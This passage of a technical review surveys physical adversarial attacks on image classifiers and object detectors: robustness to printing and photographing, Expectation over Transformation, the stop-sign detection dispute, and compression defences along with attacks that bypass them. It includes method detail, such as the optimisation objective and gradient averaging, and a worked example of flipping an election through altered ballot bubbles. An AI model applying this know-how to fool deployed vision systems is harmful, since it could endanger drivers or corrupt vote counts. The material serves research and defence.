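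The selection may also have produced different kinds of photograph for each attack. Inception v3 correctly classified 95.8% of the clean photographs in the preselected least-likely-class set, but only 81.8% in the preselected FGSM set. FGSM succeeds less often, so its filter probably kept more images already close to a class boundary. The least-likely-class method succeeds on almost everything, including images that the network recognises easily and that may return to the correct class more readily. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because each attack had its own set of images.

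To estimate whether an iterative adversarial image will still be misclassified after being photographed, an attacker can blur, rescale or compress the digital file and check whether the model still gets it wrong. The attacker can't judge this from the model's confidence in the file before those changes.

### Brightness, blur, noise and JPEG

Kurakin and colleagues also applied simple transformations to 1,000 digital images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the successful FGSM and basic iterative images, and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% of the iterative examples. No transformation destroyed all of them, and FGSM images were again the most durable.

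Blurring a picture can remove an attack's changes because it averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose an attack changes three neighbouring pixel values by +16, −16 and +16, and a blur gives them weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The change at the middle pixel becomes 4 − 8 + 4 = 0. If the attack had raised all three values by 16, the middle change would have stayed at 16. Brightening the picture adds the same amount to every pixel, so the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same unless some values reach 255. JPEG compression stores fine patterns less precisely than broad ones, so, like blur, it tends to remove changes that alternate from pixel to pixel.

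The team also tried printed images on a different model, using the TensorFlow Camera Demo, a phone app that classifies what its camera sees. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine but misclassified the altered versions. The team repeated the demonstration live at the GeekPwn event in 2016. It shows that an altered image can fool a different model even after being printed and viewed through a camera, but they did not measure how often this happens.

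### Optimising over expected transformations

Because the 2016 attacks ignored the camera, Kurakin and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such an attack. Their method was Expectation over Transformation, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later used against random preprocessing. It maximises the average, over random transformations t, of

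log p(c | t(x′)) − λ·‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and c the target class. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class after the transformation. The second penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The attack uses this penalty, weighted by λ, instead of a fixed budget ε.

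At each step, the attack draws new random transformations and averages the gradients, backpropagating through the transformations as well as the classifier. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the target's log-probability by 3 at the original size, but lowers it by 2, 2 and 1 at three other sizes. An ordinary targeted attack would brighten the pixel, but the new attack darkens it because the average effect is −0.5. The basic iterative method can use the same averaged gradient and keep its signed steps and clipping, but it must then compute one gradient per transformation in every iteration.

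For flat images, the transformations included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. Athalye and colleagues chose a random target class for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, altered the photographs and tested each one under 1,000 new transformations. On average, Inception v3 predicted the target 96.4% of the time and the correct class 0.9% of the time.

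They then treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as the transformation and optimised the colours on its surface. For the physical versions, they also simulated camera noise, lighting and errors in the printer's colours. In 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle from many viewpoints, the network classified it as a rifle, the chosen target, in 82 and as a turtle in 2. It classified a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. When the network did not predict the target class, it often predicted a similar one, such as a revolver instead of a rifle.

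These results cover only two objects. Surviving a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image, and some of the changes were noticeable. The method also doesn't guarantee that the changes will survive conditions outside the simulated range.

### The dispute over stop signs

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these attacks hardly threatened self-driving cars. A car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles, so a pattern that works from only one position would fool it briefly. The control system could take a majority vote over successive video frames.

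They altered pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that locates and labels objects in a scene. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The destruction rate for the iterative attack rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. For FGSM, with a very large ε of 51, it rose from 78% to 82%. When they attached altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it, the detector rarely made a mistake. It mistook one sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the others.

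The percentages from 1.5 metres are weaker evidence than they appear, because the detector found only 28% of the clean signs at that distance, compared with 65% at 0.5 metres, which left few signs for an attack to hide. Greater distance also didn't always make attacks less effective. For FGSM signs made to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres, although the 22% seems to rest on only nine signs. Lu and colleagues attributed the fall to the coarser patterns produced by the attack on the classifier. They also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because much of it was directed at outputs unrelated to the stop sign.

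They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, confirming that ordinary adversarial images were fragile. Inception v3 had labelled one such image of a cat a desktop computer, but recognised the cat when the image was enlarged by a factor of 1.002. However, optimising over random rescaling produced an image that fooled the network at all the desired sizes, and including rotations, shifts and noise in the optimisation made the image robust to those too. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Goodfellow said that the original results already showed the altered signs interfering with the detector. David Forsyth, a co-author of the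 stop-sign paper, said the correct conclusion was that "more research is needed".

Athalye's reply answered the argument about distance, but it used a classifier. Fooling a detector is harder because it has to find the object itself and may frame it slightly differently each time, whereas a classifier receives an image already cropped to the object. In October, a follow-up from the Illinois group, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported that another team's altered signs failed against two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described physical patterns that fooled both, though the changes had to be large.

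Other groups had similar results. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that made a detector miss stop signs, and *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes altered signs that a person could still read correctly, though they would probably notice the changes. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), attacks on detectors need changes large enough for the camera to capture.

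Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. Physical attacks can work from many viewpoints, but the successful attacks on stop signs used conspicuous patterns, much more visible than the faint changes that a budget of 16 allows. An attacker who can make conspicuous changes also has simpler options. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

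### Small changes through scanners and cameras

In recent tests, printing still removed much of the effect of attacks that weren't designed to survive it, though the amount depended heavily on the classifier. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) altered blank ballot bubbles so that a vote-counting model would read them as filled in. They used Auto-PGD with a loss based on the logits, because cross-entropy gave gradients of zero on several of their models. They then printed 500 altered bubbles on a laser printer, scanned them and used a separate network to remove some of the printing noise before classifying them.

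At ε = 16, the attack fooled all six models on every digital image. After printing and scanning, a simple linear classifier still misread every bubble, and the vision transformer CaiT misread 86.4%. Accuracy recovered to 84.4% for a second transformer, 96.2% for a ResNet-20 and 100% for two other convolutional networks. A laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which disrupts faint changes. Mahmood and colleagues did not include the printer or the noise-removing network in the attack, so the recovered accuracies may not hold against an attacker who includes them.

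A low success rate can be enough to change the result of an election. In one worked example, a candidate trails by two points and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If every ballot carries the altered bubble and the model misreads 10% of them, the trailing candidate wins. The calculation assumes that 30% of the voters whose ballots then show two choices submit them anyway, which cancels those votes.

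Cameras add variation even when nothing in the scene moves. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared photographs of the same still scene taken 30 seconds apart with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. In one comparison, 72% of the pixels differed, and the largest difference was 96 brightness steps, six times the maximum change for an attack limited to 16 steps per pixel. This noise does not necessarily erase an attack, because random changes largely cancel out in the network. The paper concludes that attackers should optimise with real equipment, and its own method optimises a pattern by projecting it onto an object and filming the result.

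One comparison offers poor evidence that iterative attacks are fragile when the viewpoint changes. In *One Noise to Rule Them All*, Ergezer, Duong and colleagues (2024) computed changes for some views of computer-rendered objects and added them to other views. At a noise level of 15%, classifier accuracy on the new views was 32% under the basic iterative method and 4% under FGSM. But the iterative method was also weaker on the original views, where accuracy was 35%, compared with 8% under FGSM. Extra gradient steps should have made it stronger there, so the attack was probably faulty. The test also used only 25 new images.

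### Compression as a defence

JPEG compression can stop an attacker who doesn't expect it. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) ran ten iterations of the basic iterative method at ε = 8 on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. This reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 4% accuracy. Compressing each image at JPEG quality 25 before classification raised accuracy to 98%, but it fell to 21% when the attack computed its gradients through a smooth approximation of JPEG. For a vision transformer, the corresponding accuracies were 1%, 56% and 4%.

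With all 1,000 classes, JPEG compression lost almost all its protective effect when the attacker accounted for it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on JPEG-compressed images as 70.3% without an attack and 60.8% under an attack at ε = 8 that ignored the compression. Their strongest attack, which used gradients from a small network trained to imitate JPEG, reduced accuracy to 0.24%. Even the simplest form of BPDA, which ignores the compression only in the backward pass, reduced it to 10.0%.

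Newer compression methods use neural networks to fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where the original detail is lost. With one of these, CRDR, accuracy at ε = 8 was 21.2% under the strongest of several attacks tailored to the defence. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic detail provides genuine robustness. But in their own longer test on a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy fell from 24.4% after 10 iterations to 6.5% after 400, which suggests that much of the 21.2% came from stopping the attack after ten iterations. Realism still helped at the smaller budget of ε = 4, where accuracy after 400 iterations was 19.2% with realistic detail and 7.7% with less of it.

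Compression can also reduce the accuracy of the system it is meant to protect. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested software that tells generated images from real ones against attacks with budgets from 2 to 8. JPEG compression at quality 90 weakened the attacks slightly, but stronger compression reduced accuracy more than it restored it.

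Attackers who account for compression don't always regain their full success rate. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a visible patch that makes robots fail at their tasks. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%. Including the compression in the optimisation raised it to only 28.7%, well below the rate without JPEG.
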